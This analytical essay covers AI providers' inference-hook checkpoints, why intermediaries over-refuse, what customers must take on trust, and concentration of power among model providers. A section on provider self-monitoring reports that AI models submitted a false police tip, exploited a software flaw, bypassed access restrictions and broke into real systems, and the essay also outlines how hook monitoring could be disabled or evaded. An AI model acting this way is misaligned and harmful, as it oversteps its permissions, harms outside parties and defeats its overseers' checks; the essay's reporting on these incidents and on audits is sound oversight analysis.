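Most of banks' work to detect money laundering has no visible result. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up with the bank on 4% of its reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, because the group wants lighter duties for banks and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. But Europol, the EU's police agency, also found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about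 10% of reports further and confiscated about 1% of criminal proceeds. None of these figures measures how much laundering the system deters.

Banks can also avoid trouble by refusing customers who might be risky. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018). An estimated 80% limited or did not offer accounts to customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted more regulatory scrutiny. A bank that avoids a whole category of customers, such as money-transfer businesses, will turn away some honest ones, though the survey doesn't show how many.

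Customers have little chance to appeal a suspicious-activity report because American law forbids the bank from telling them about it. The law also protects banks from civil suits over these reports. A customer whose account is closed may never learn the reason.

Regulators may not notice wrongful refusals either. In Japan, some game developers say they can't receive overseas income through their banks. The financial regulator had not recognized this as a problem, and a maker of adult games published a template to help others report it, according to *海外ゲーム収益が日本の銀行で受け取れない「いわゆるデバンキング問題」、金融庁では問題として認識されず* (ずんこ。, 2026).

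### Why intermediaries refuse too much

Suppose a host thinks there is a probability *p* that a file infringes copyright. Leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *L* is what the host pays for a missed violation. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, where *W* is what the host pays for a wrong refusal. Removal is cheaper for the host when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

According to Urban and colleagues, US copyright penalties can reach $150,000 per work, and a user whose lawful file is removed is very unlikely to win a case against the host. If a wrong removal costs the host $50 in lost business, and the host expects the maximum penalty for every infringing file it keeps, removing a file is less expensive on average whenever the chance of infringement exceeds 50 / 150,050, or about one in 3,000. Such a host would remove a file even if it were 99.9% sure the file was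 lawful.

Hosts don't pay the maximum every time. If owners sued and won over one missed file in a hundred, *L* would be $1,500 and the threshold would be about 3%. Now suppose a missed violation does $1,000 of harm to society and a wrong removal does $200. It would then be best for society if the host removed files only when *p* is above about 17%, but the host would also remove every file with *p* between 3% and 17%.

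These numbers are invented, except for the statutory maximum, but the interviews fit the pattern. One host described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". Others pushed back against bad notices, partly because they needed their users' goodwill, which in this model means *W* was higher for them.

The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if fines for missed money laundering are too high, banks report so many harmless transactions that investigators have trouble finding the important ones.

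Governments can also press intermediaries not to refuse customers. In August 2025 President Trump signed an order against denying people financial services over their political or religious beliefs or lawful business, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026). In March 2026 the chairman of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard, which campaigners had asked to refuse more customers, about such refusals. American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking* reported that he also told Visa and Mastercard to stop banks in their networks from refusing customers on these grounds.

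The same formula predicts too little blocking when an intermediary loses more from refusals than from misses. A model provider may lose business if its checkpoint often interrupts customers, while a leak mostly hurts the bank and the people whose data leaked. Anthropic's choice to fail open by default is consistent with this. If a law made providers pay for every leak, they would have a strong reason to reverse that default.

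### Cloud companies as enforcers

Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposed using a different chokepoint for AI rules. Developers often train large models on computers they rent from cloud companies, which can see who is renting and how much computing power they use. The proposal gives these companies four jobs:

- As securers, they would protect AI models and the data centers that run them from theft and attack.
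- As record keepers, they would collect information about large AI customers that governments could use.
- As verifiers, they would check customers' claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model.
- As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

This has some advantages over copyright takedown. Few customers can afford the largest training runs, and measuring computing power requires much less judgement than reading content. But a cloud company would learn much less about what a model is used for than a model provider can learn from inference requests. Developers could also move to another country's cloud or buy their own chips, which is again the problem that Kraakman's third condition addresses.

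The United States began to adopt parts of the idea. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained certain powerful models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

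In May 2025 the department took a narrower step under existing export controls. It warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or certain other countries will use advanced chips to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning gives them a reason to look into suspicious customers, but it falls well short of the four roles.

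### When the customer chooses the rule

In most of these cases, somebody imposed the rules on the people being checked. With inference hooks, the bank asks for the check and chooses the rule. The bank may face fines and angry customers if the server misses a leak, and it loses employees' time if the server blocks harmless email. Because both kinds of mistake harm the bank, it has a reason to balance them, which a copyright host often lacks.

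The bank can also change or drop a bad rule. Valve could do neither with Mastercard's rule, and it might have lost the ability to take card payments if it had refused to comply.

This comparison is less reassuring for everyone else. Employees have to work under rules their managers chose. A customer waiting for an answer about an overdraft fee may never know that the security server blocked it. The security vendor will probably hear more about one embarrassing leak than about a hundred harmless emails it stopped, so its standard rules may be too strict. The bank may use the vendor's product with few changes.

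The difference could also disappear if a regulator required the bank to use a checkpoint and fined it only for leaks. The bank would then have much the same reason to block too much as a host that receives a copyright notice.

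## What must a customer take on trust?

The bank chooses its own rules, but Anthropic applies them on servers that the bank can't inspect. The bank can still use Anthropic's signature to confirm who sent each message that reached the security server, and it has its own records of the verdicts it returned and the emails that left its mail system. But it can't directly observe whether Anthropic sent every request it should have, or whether the model waited for the verdict.

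Deliberate cheating is probably the smaller worry, since Anthropic sells this check and would gain little by secretly skipping it. Bugs and wrong settings are much more likely and can be just as hard for a customer to notice.

### Was every request checked?

The signature can't reveal a missing message. Anthropic now requires a signing key, but organizations that turned on hooks before that rule still get unsigned requests until an administrator creates a key. Until then, their security servers can't use a signature to tell a real request from a forged one.

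The bank can detect some skipped checks. Each prompt message contains the whole conversation, so if Anthropic skips the check on an employee's second question and runs it on the third, the server receives a conversation that includes a question it never approved. But if Anthropic skips the check on the last request in a conversation, or on every request, the bank receives no later message that would reveal the gap. The method also works poorly if the bank has Anthropic check only a percentage of requests, because the bank can't tell a skipped request from one that Anthropic didn't select.

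The bank can't use the audit log to compare Anthropic's total with its own, because the log omits the requests that the server allowed, which are nearly all of them. The log does list denials and changes to the settings. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it records individual failed checks only if the bank has chosen to fail open.

The settings page also has a panel that reports the health of the security server. Anthropic calls the panel best-effort and warns that it displays zero failures if it can't read its own counters. It keeps only the ten most recent errors and clears them an hour after the last one, so an administrator who arrives at 9 a.m. may see no sign of an outage at 3 a.m.

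Some failures happen inside Anthropic's systems, usually before it has contacted the vendor's server. If the bank has chosen to fail open, the request goes ahead and the vendor has no record of it. The bank learns of the failure only from Anthropic, whose log labels it an internal error.

The security scans and code reviews that Anthropic hosts are even harder to check. Hooks don't cover them, and Anthropic says customers see the results but not the transcripts. If a scan included a file of customer records that someone had left in the bank's code, the bank could not look up what the model had read.

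### Comparing the logs

The bank can narrow these gaps by comparing records from different systems. If the vendor attaches a reference number to each denial, Anthropic copies that number into its own log, so the bank can easily match denials. For allowed requests, the bank has to download the stored conversations through Anthropic's Compliance API and check whether the vendor received each one.

| Records to compare | What a mismatch could reveal | What would stay hidden |
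|---|---|---|
| The vendor's denials and the denials in Anthropic's log | A denial that Anthropic did not apply | Whether the model read a prompt before Anthropic blocked it |
| Conversations stored by Anthropic and messages received by the vendor | A conversation that nobody checked | A conversation missing from both |
| Emails in the bank's mail system and tool calls approved by the vendor | An email the agent sent without approval | Leaks that don't involve email |

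Many mismatches will have innocent explanations, such as an exempt employee, but others will be worth finding. For example, if the vendor's server denies an email after six seconds, the vendor's log will contain a denial while Anthropic's contains a timeout. If the system is set to fail open, the email will have gone out.

The first two comparisons depend on Anthropic's records, so they can't expose a bug that kept a conversation out of both the check and the archive. The third is stronger because the bank's mail system keeps its records independently of Anthropic. A bank that cares mostly about what is sent outside the bank should probably start with the third. None of the comparisons shows whether the verdicts were right.

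### The vendor and the administrators

The security vendor receives every checked conversation, most of which break no rule, and it can archive them all. Anthropic's hook system keeps no copy of the text, but that doesn't restrict the vendor, so the bank has to limit storage in its contract with the vendor. A break-in at a large vendor could expose the conversations of many companies.

An intruder could also make the vendor's server answer "allow" to every request. Anthropic would still receive valid verdicts on time, and the health panel would show no problems. The bank's only warning would be that denials had stopped, which the bank might take to mean that its staff were following the rules.

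The bank can avoid relying on a vendor by running the security server itself. That takes engineers, but so does supervising a vendor. Large customers Anthropic asked about data storage said adding another company to handle their data was a lot of work, because they have to notify their own customers and update contracts.

The bank must trust some of its own people too. Anyone with the Owner or Primary owner role can switch enforcement off, and the change takes effect within about a minute. An owner can also change the address of the security server, so an intruder with an owner's login could send the conversations to their own server, approve everything and keep a copy. Anthropic has guarded against a small part of this attack by erasing the stored credentials when the address changes, so that they aren't sent to the new server.

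An honest administrator can also cause a gap by switching the whole feature off and on again, because enforcement then stays off until somebody turns it on separately. Anthropic's log records changes to the settings, so the bank can set an alert for them. The alert should go to somebody who can't make the changes.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic also runs its own checks for misuse, and these raise a different problem of trust. Many regulated companies want zero data retention, an agreement that the model provider does not keep their prompts and responses. But some attacks can only be recognized across many requests, because each request may look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen logins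 from one session to the next.

Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 model, and many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In September 2026 it announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November. It works in four steps:

1. The system stores the bank's prompts and responses in the bank's own cloud account. The bank controls the encryption keys and decides who can open the data.
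2. Automated software searches a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as signs of a stolen login or of work on a cyberattack.
3. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses.
4. The bank's security team collects the case and investigates, using the conversations in its own storage.

According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage, and their staff can't read the conversations. That eases a worry for a bank, whose conversations may include legal advice or unannounced deals that few people are allowed to see. The bank can also log access to its storage, which gives it some evidence of its own about who has opened the data.

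The Stack noted that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Both the model and the monitoring software have to read prompts in plain text, so a customer's encryption keys protect only the stored copy. One bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement described this arrangement accurately: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

The customer must still trust the quality of that detection. A month without any Safety Cases could mean that nobody misused the bank's account or that the software missed the misuse. The banks involved in the design seem to have concentrated on custody. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a banking security group worked on who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may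 look, but it does not list how often detection fails among those topics.

People outside the bank have a further reason for doubt, because the cases go to the bank's own staff. If an employee uses the agent to defraud strangers, those strangers have to rely on the bank to act on a report that embarrasses it.

If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a version that Google manages, Amazon or Google runs the system and its safeguards instead of Anthropic, and the data stays within the cloud company's environment. A bank that does this has to trust the cloud company to run the software properly, although it may already trust that company with most of its other data. A bank that moves there for this reason would also lose its inference hooks.

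Even with Anthropic, a bank may not yet be able to use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and inference hooks together. In September, Anthropic promised the safeguards for Claude Enterprise, the only plan with inference hooks, but Pogorelec's November list of where the beta is available doesn't include that plan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the 30-day retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use Anthropic's most capable models.

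### How well does a provider monitor itself?

If hooks quietly stopped working for some requests, the bank would hope Anthropic noticed. The best evidence on how quickly Anthropic notices problems comes from its own testing and internal use of its models, and that evidence isn't very encouraging.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

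Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that call, reports that Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had notified every government agency involved. It also said it was changing its training. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

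The police were less forgiving. They said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. They called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Philadelphia police say AI companies must 'take all appropriate steps necessary'*. Landymore (2026) stressed in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police heard nothing for months.

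Most of that delay may have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Citing TechCrunch, Mitchell (2026) says in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If so, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out. Anthropic is right that this case did little harm, but that was because the tip went to spam, not because of Anthropic's monitoring.

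A more serious set of incidents shows that a search can miss things. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three in which it had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

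Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found no other case as severe. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, SecurityWeek reports, the model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside parties installed.

Anthropic had the evidence of the fourth break-in for about seven months but found it only after agreeing to show its records to someone else. This is a good argument for outside audits, since agreeing to one may prompt a company to find problems before the auditor has read anything.

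It is less clear how far these cases apply to inference hooks. Software can find a request without a verdict much more easily than it can find a model behaving badly, so Anthropic might notice a broken hook sooner. But Anthropic had full transcripts of its own tests, and it may keep much less of a customer's traffic. Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic's own disclosures, so a provider that published nothing would look better even if it were worse.

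### Ways to need less trust

The easiest remedy is for the bank to send its own test requests. An employee with an ordinary account types a random phrase into Claude, and the bank checks whether the phrase reached its security server. Anthropic's built-in connection test can't replace this, because Anthropic labels those messages as tests and they show only that the server responds.

Suppose Anthropic's systems skip a share *s* of requests at random, and the bank plants *n* tests. The chance that at least one test exposes the fault is:

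1 − (1 − *s*)*ⁿ*

If *s* is 1%, running 300 tests at ten a day takes a month and gives a 95% chance of catching the fault. At the bank in the earlier example, this fault would let about two violations a day go unchecked. If *s* is 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 tests for the same chance, which would take ten months at that pace.

Real faults are rarely random, so the bank should vary its tests. If checks fail mostly on conversations with huge attachments, for example, testing with short typed phrases will never reveal it. The bank should also plant some fake card numbers that the vendor's server ought to deny, which would expose a server that approves everything.

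An outside auditor could examine what the bank can't reach, by reading the code that calls the security server, confirming that Anthropic is running that version, and checking a sample of real requests to see whether each has a verdict. Some outsiders already scrutinize Anthropic, but not to audit customers' hooks. SecurityWeek reports that METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, as part of an investigation into the break-ins. Anthropic has also praised British and American government institutes for testing its safeguards. Anthropic changed how hooks work several times between August and November, so an audit of them would have to be repeated or continuous.

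Hardware attestation could help the bank check which version is running. A chip measures the software that a server loads and signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The bank, or an auditor acting for it, can compare that measurement with the one for a version that somebody has inspected. If they match, the bank no longer has to take Anthropic's word for what that server loaded. But attestation doesn't show that Anthropic sent every request through that server, or that the inspected code was free of bugs. It would also be a nuisance for a company that updates its software constantly. Anthropic's documentation for inference hooks doesn't describe an attestation feature.

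Published statistics would be easier to provide. Anthropic (2026) publishes case studies of people misusing its models, which are useful to security teams but don't show how often misuse happens. For hooks, the most useful figure would be the share of eligible requests that went unchecked because of a fault at Anthropic. Such faults already have a separate label in its audit log. The bank would still have to trust the figure, but it could compare it with the results of its own planted tests, and Anthropic would find a large difference hard to explain.

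A bank that finds all this insufficient could pay more to run Claude inside its own data centers, an option Amazon announced on 2 December in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). The bank could then place its own checkpoint between its staff and the model and keep the logs itself, though it would still depend on software from Amazon and Anthropic.

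## How much power does this concentrate in a few companies?

Even if the bank ran Claude in its own data centers, it would still depend on one of a few companies for the model. How much power those companies have depends on whether they control the traffic (the prompts and tool calls that pass through their servers), whether they have the technical ability to stop it, and whether they have the authority to decide what to stop.

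A company can decide what gets blocked without carrying the traffic or being able to block it. When stores removed computer games in 2025, Valve said payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule, though Mastercard didn't carry the games and couldn't have deleted them. With inference hooks, Anthropic has the traffic and can stop it, while the bank decides what to stop or pays its vendor to decide. A vendor with hundreds of customers may therefore have a lot of influence over what office workers can send to Claude, even though it can't stop a message itself.

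### Market shares

Some of the best current figures come from Ramp, which sells corporate cards to American businesses and can see what they pay for. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Ramp's customers probably use more AI than the average American business.

Many of these businesses pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Ramp, 3.6% of all businesses, or 6.4% of those that pay for AI, used platforms that offer many models, which implies that about 56% of businesses pay for AI. The shares that pay each company, 43.8% and 39.8%, add up to 83.6%, so at least 27% of all businesses, or about half of those that pay for AI, must pay both. A firm with two suppliers can move work between them fairly easily, which limits what either can demand.

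Shares of spending look different. A survey by the venture capital firm a16z found that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on models, while Anthropic and Google were gaining. That survey is older, since respondents were still predicting what would happen in 2026, and the ranking has probably changed. But the same few companies lead on both measures. Menlo Ventures (2025) also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the leading sellers of access to models.

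Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts businesses' spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the size of the whole market a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the market looking large.

These figures show how much traffic a few companies could check or stop if they chose to or were forced to. They don't measure how much traffic goes through a checkpoint. A provider could have 40% of businesses as customers and check only a tiny fraction of their requests, because inference hooks cover only Enterprise customers who turn them on.

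Customers have some power too, but not equal amounts. According to Ramp, the top 1% of firms by spending account for the vast majority of the providers' business revenue. In August, the median firm in this group spent about $7,200 per employee. Anthropic designed its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards after regulated customers objected to its data retention. A ten-person company with the same objection would probably have had to accept the retention or leave.

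### What the customer decides and what the provider decides

There is a good case that inference hooks leave the important decisions with the customer. The bank can enforce rules that Anthropic has no interest in. Anthropic itself suggests some of these, such as limiting which models staff may use, restricting particular projects or blocking use outside working hours. Anthropic also publishes the format of its messages, so the bank can build its own security server or switch vendors by changing an address.

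But Anthropic decides which cases the bank gets to judge and what the security server may see. It chose to leave gaps in coverage, such as the model's final answers, and it can exempt its own features. For example, Anthropic runs the model to build what it calls smart reports. The hook checks what an employee types when creating a report, but the bank can't check the model calls that produce it. If the bank requires inspection of every model call, it can't use smart reports.

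Anthropic also decides when the terms change. During the beta, it warned vendors that technical details such as field names and the structure of requests might change. Most such changes are harmless, and some help customers, such as the added check on tool calls. But vendors have to rewrite their software on Anthropic's schedule, and a bank that disagrees with a change can only complain or stop using the product.

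Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, offers a way to judge when this kind of control becomes dangerous. He argues that a company's contracts and technical choices can work like government rules when the people affected can't negotiate them. On his account, the risk to people's rights is greatest when four conditions hold together:

- people need the service to take part in economic or social life;
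- the provider is hard to replace;
- its decisions are opaque;
- nobody can get those decisions effectively reviewed.

A large bank probably doesn't meet all four conditions, since it can pay a second provider and negotiate with the first. One of its employees is in a weaker position because she may need Claude to do her job, can't choose another provider, and may not learn which rule blocked her message. But the bank wrote or bought that rule, so it holds most of the power over her. A small software company whose only product is built on Claude may come closest to meeting the conditions with respect to Anthropic. Marciniak developed this test from a literature review and hasn't applied it to cases like these.

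### When everyone's check fails at once

Concentration also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose 1,000 companies each run their own security server, and each server is down 0.5% of the time. If the failures are independent, then at any moment about five companies have no working check. The chance that more than 15 are down at once is less than one in 10,000.

Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies rely on one server that is also down 0.5% of the time. The average number of companies without a check at any given time is still five, but all 1,000 lose it together for about 44 hours a year. If the companies divide equally among four vendors, the result is in between.

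| Arrangement | Average number of companies down | Share of the time any company is down | Companies down in a typical failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 separate servers | 5 | 99.3% | about 5 |
| Four vendors with 250 customers each | 5 | 2.0% | 250 |
| One shared server | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

A single company would see no difference, because its own check is down 0.5% of the time in every row. But if the companies fail open, a shared outage leaves all 1,000 of them unprotected at once, and the timing may be public knowledge. With separate servers, an attacker would have to find the five companies that happened to be exposed. If the companies fail closed, all their agents stop at the same time, and a customer who can't get an answer from one bank may not get one from another.

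But a specialist with engineers on duty all night may run a better server than most of its customers could. If the shared server were down only 0.1% of the time, the average number of companies down at any moment would fall from five to one, and all of them would be down together for about nine hours a year. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse it is for everyone to fail together than separately, which nobody seems to have measured for AI checks.

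Wrong verdicts may be a bigger problem than outages. An attacker who finds hidden instructions that one vendor's software fails to recognize can use them against all of that vendor's customers. One bad update to the vendor's rules could block harmless work at hundreds of companies at once.

Real customers are probably closest to the middle row of the table. When Anthropic launched inference hooks, it told customers to use the same server that their other tools already report to, and named Netskope, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Zscaler as vendors. Companies can also use other vendors or build their own server, but there are no public figures on how many choose each option. Some vendors serve more than one AI product. *Design Decisions*, a developer's documentation for a check in the coding tool Cursor, describes sending prompts to the same Palo Alto Networks service that now connects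 to Claude. An outage of that service could affect a company's use of both Cursor and Claude.

Switching vendors would not protect anyone from a fault in Anthropic's own software, since every inference hook depends on it.

### Rules that providers write themselves

Customers have much less say over the provider's usage policy. If the bank's server allows a request that breaks this policy, Anthropic can still refuse to serve the bank.

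Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 AI developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 different restrictions on use. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, OpenAI's contained 46, and that of Writer, a smaller company, contained 14. The most common were bans on misinformation and on harassment, which 26 policies had. Only nine policies explicitly restricted political content, and only eight explicitly restricted medical advice.

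These counts exaggerate the differences somewhat, because Klyman counted a restriction only if a policy used nearly identical wording, which left out developers that banned the same thing in other words. Still, the policies clearly differed, and a company that switched providers might have found that the new one prohibited part of its business. Some developers also used their policies to keep out competitors or particular industries.

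Klyman found that developers alone decided what was acceptable and rarely explained how they enforced their decisions. A policy might let a developer close a customer's account or limit how many requests the customer can make, but outsiders usually couldn't tell how often the developer did either.

A more recent study suggests that openness hasn't improved much. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Two of the questions cover how a company enforces its usage policy and how often it does so. The average total score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

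Part of that fall may come from changes to the test, since the researchers rewrote the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But the scores of companies they had assessed before also fell, with Anthropic down 5 points, Google down 6 and OpenAI down 14. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models and the models' effects. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a provider enforces its rules evenly or mostly against customers it would rather not have.

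AI companies don't need to be secretive to do business. IBM scored 95 for transparency, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better than the rest. Their customers may ask more questions before signing, although the study doesn't test this explanation. The largest American developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to try for a high one.

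Publishing more would help customers and researchers check the rules, but it would not settle who should write them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that better procedures do not give private companies the right to govern. His main example is Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The board can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta's having so much control over public speech. Abiri wants public institutions to write or constrain the most consequential rules, and he wants the people affected to have a real way to object.

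The argument for public control gets stronger as the number of realistic alternatives falls, which is one reason market shares matter here. A reasonable objection is that ordinary businesses set rules for their customers and aren't expected to put them to a vote, but people who dislike a restaurant's dress code, for example, can eat somewhere else.

### Influence over legislation

If public institutions write the rules, the companies will try to influence them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported in March 2026 that similar bills on AI chatbots had appeared in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. They resembled a new Oregon law that includes protections for children who use chatbots, but were easier on companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could include products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited when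 people harmed by a chatbot could sue.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Transformer did not establish that Google had drafted any of the bills, and Google did not answer Transformer's questions. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had not seen a model bill but that Google was "consistent on what they want to see".

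Companies routinely suggest amendments, and legislators can learn useful things from them. The similar exemptions suggest that somebody coordinated the bills, but they don't show who. The bills concern what chatbots say to the public, not a bank's data policy, but they are relevant here because a few companies could end up carrying the traffic, writing their own usage policies and influencing the laws meant to limit both.

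### Should providers have to serve their competitors?

A provider can also cut off a customer altogether. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue for restricting this power because the leading providers compete with software companies that buy their models. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and sells its own coding tool, Claude Code.

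In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Nobody suggested that Windsurf's customers were dangerous, but an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to keep selling Claude to a company that was joining a rival.

Ramzanali and Wheeler would bar providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, and from cutting off a customer because it competes with them. Providers also could not use a customer's data to copy its products. Their model is the law that required railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve customers on equal terms. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already restricts some large platforms in similar ways, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

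Their case has some weaknesses. Windsurf is their only example of a model provider cutting off a competitor, and otherwise they argue from incentives and the history of other industries. They also write, citing Menlo Ventures, that payments for access to models passed $37 billion in 2025, which seems too high. Given Menlo's growth figure for 2026, $37 billion looks like the whole market for business AI in 2025, and Menlo said more than half of that spending went to applications.

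The main counterargument is that providers need to be free to refuse dangerous customers. A fraud ring may pay its bills on time and give a plausible account of its business. The provider may have only a suspicious pattern as evidence, and if it must explain that pattern, the ring learns what to avoid. A provider that fears a lawsuit over every refusal will probably refuse less often.

The formula for copyright hosts shows how large this effect could be. A provider minimizes its expected costs by refusing a customer when the probability that the customer is dangerous exceeds *W* / (*W* + *L*), where *W* is the cost of a wrong refusal and *L* is the cost of serving a dangerous customer. If *L* is $10,000 and *W* is $500 in lost business, the provider refuses anyone with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a new law adds $4,500 in expected legal costs to each wrong refusal, the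 threshold rises to about 33%.

This is a good argument against a duty to serve everyone, but a weaker one against a ban on refusing competitors. A provider could still drop a suspected fraudster if the law applied only to refusals meant to protect the provider's own products. But the motive would be hard to prove. Some usage policies have banned both competitors and malware, so a provider could present a commercial decision as a safety decision. One solution would be to let providers cut off a customer immediately but require them to give their reasons afterward to an independent reviewer, who could keep detection methods secret.

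Providers could also use checkpoints to favor their own products. A bank that buys Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can use inference hooks. If it buys a rival agent that a startup built on the Claude Platform, the hooks don't apply, and the startup has to provide its own check. There may be good technical reasons for this difference, but it gives regulated customers one more reason to buy from Anthropic.

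### Other places to put a check

A company that doesn't want to depend on the provider can put checks elsewhere, such as in an AI gateway, a server that the company places between its own software and the models it uses. The gateway can inspect the whole request, including the system prompt, and the model's answer before anyone reads it. The same gateway can handle models from several providers.

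A gateway can work with inference hooks. TrueFoundry, which sells gateways, explains how to use its own as the security server for Claude. The bank could then apply one set of rules to both the software it builds and its employees' use of Claude Enterprise. TrueFoundry advises customers to base the time limit on their slowest 1% of checks rather than the average, because otherwise many slow checks would count as failures.

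A gateway is harder to use with products the company doesn't control. The bank can easily change where its own software sends requests, but requests from a chatbot on an employee's personal phone will probably never pass through the bank's network.

Checks can also run on the user's device, inside the agent program. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes checks that can block a command, record every tool call, ask a person for approval or change data as it passes through. The bank could use a check that changes data to black out all but the last four digits of each account number, which inference hooks can't do. But somebody has to install and maintain the software on every device, and an employee or intruder who controls the device may be able to switch it off.

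These checks can fail too. By default, the check for Cursor lets activity continue if the scan fails. Its developer explains that "Security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". A check on the device may also be no faster than one on the provider's servers, because a call to the outside security service takes about 0.6 seconds.

The last option is to put the check in the system the agent is trying to use. The bank's mail server could block any outgoing message with account numbers belonging to more than one customer. The server would have no information about why the agent wrote the message, and it could not stop the model from reading the forty records. But it would stop the leak whichever model the agent used, and would also block the message if an employee made the same mistake by hand.

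| Where the check sits | What it can see | Main cost | Works across several providers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers | Conversations and tool calls in the products the provider covers | A security server, and dependence on the provider's choices | No, although several providers' checks can use the same security vendor |
| The company's gateway | Whole requests and answers, if the traffic passes through it | Running a server that all the company's AI software depends on | Yes |
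| The user's device | Prompts, commands and tool calls inside a particular program | Installing and maintaining software on every device | Partly, since each agent program may need its own version |
| The system the agent acts on | The action and the data in it, but usually not the conversation | Changing the rules in each mail system, database or payment system | Yes |

For the email with forty customers' records, the bank should probably start with its database and mail system, where checks protect against the most serious outcome. A check at the model provider is better at catching employees who paste card numbers into a chat, since those numbers may never reach the mail system. If the bank can afford both, each gives some protection when the other fails, but the bank must then keep two sets of rules consistent.

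### Leaving for an open-weight model

The bank would depend least on a provider if it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It could put its checks wherever it liked, and the model would keep working even if the developer stopped offering it or a government ordered its withdrawal. But the bank would lose the provider's monitoring for misuse and have to watch for stolen logins itself.

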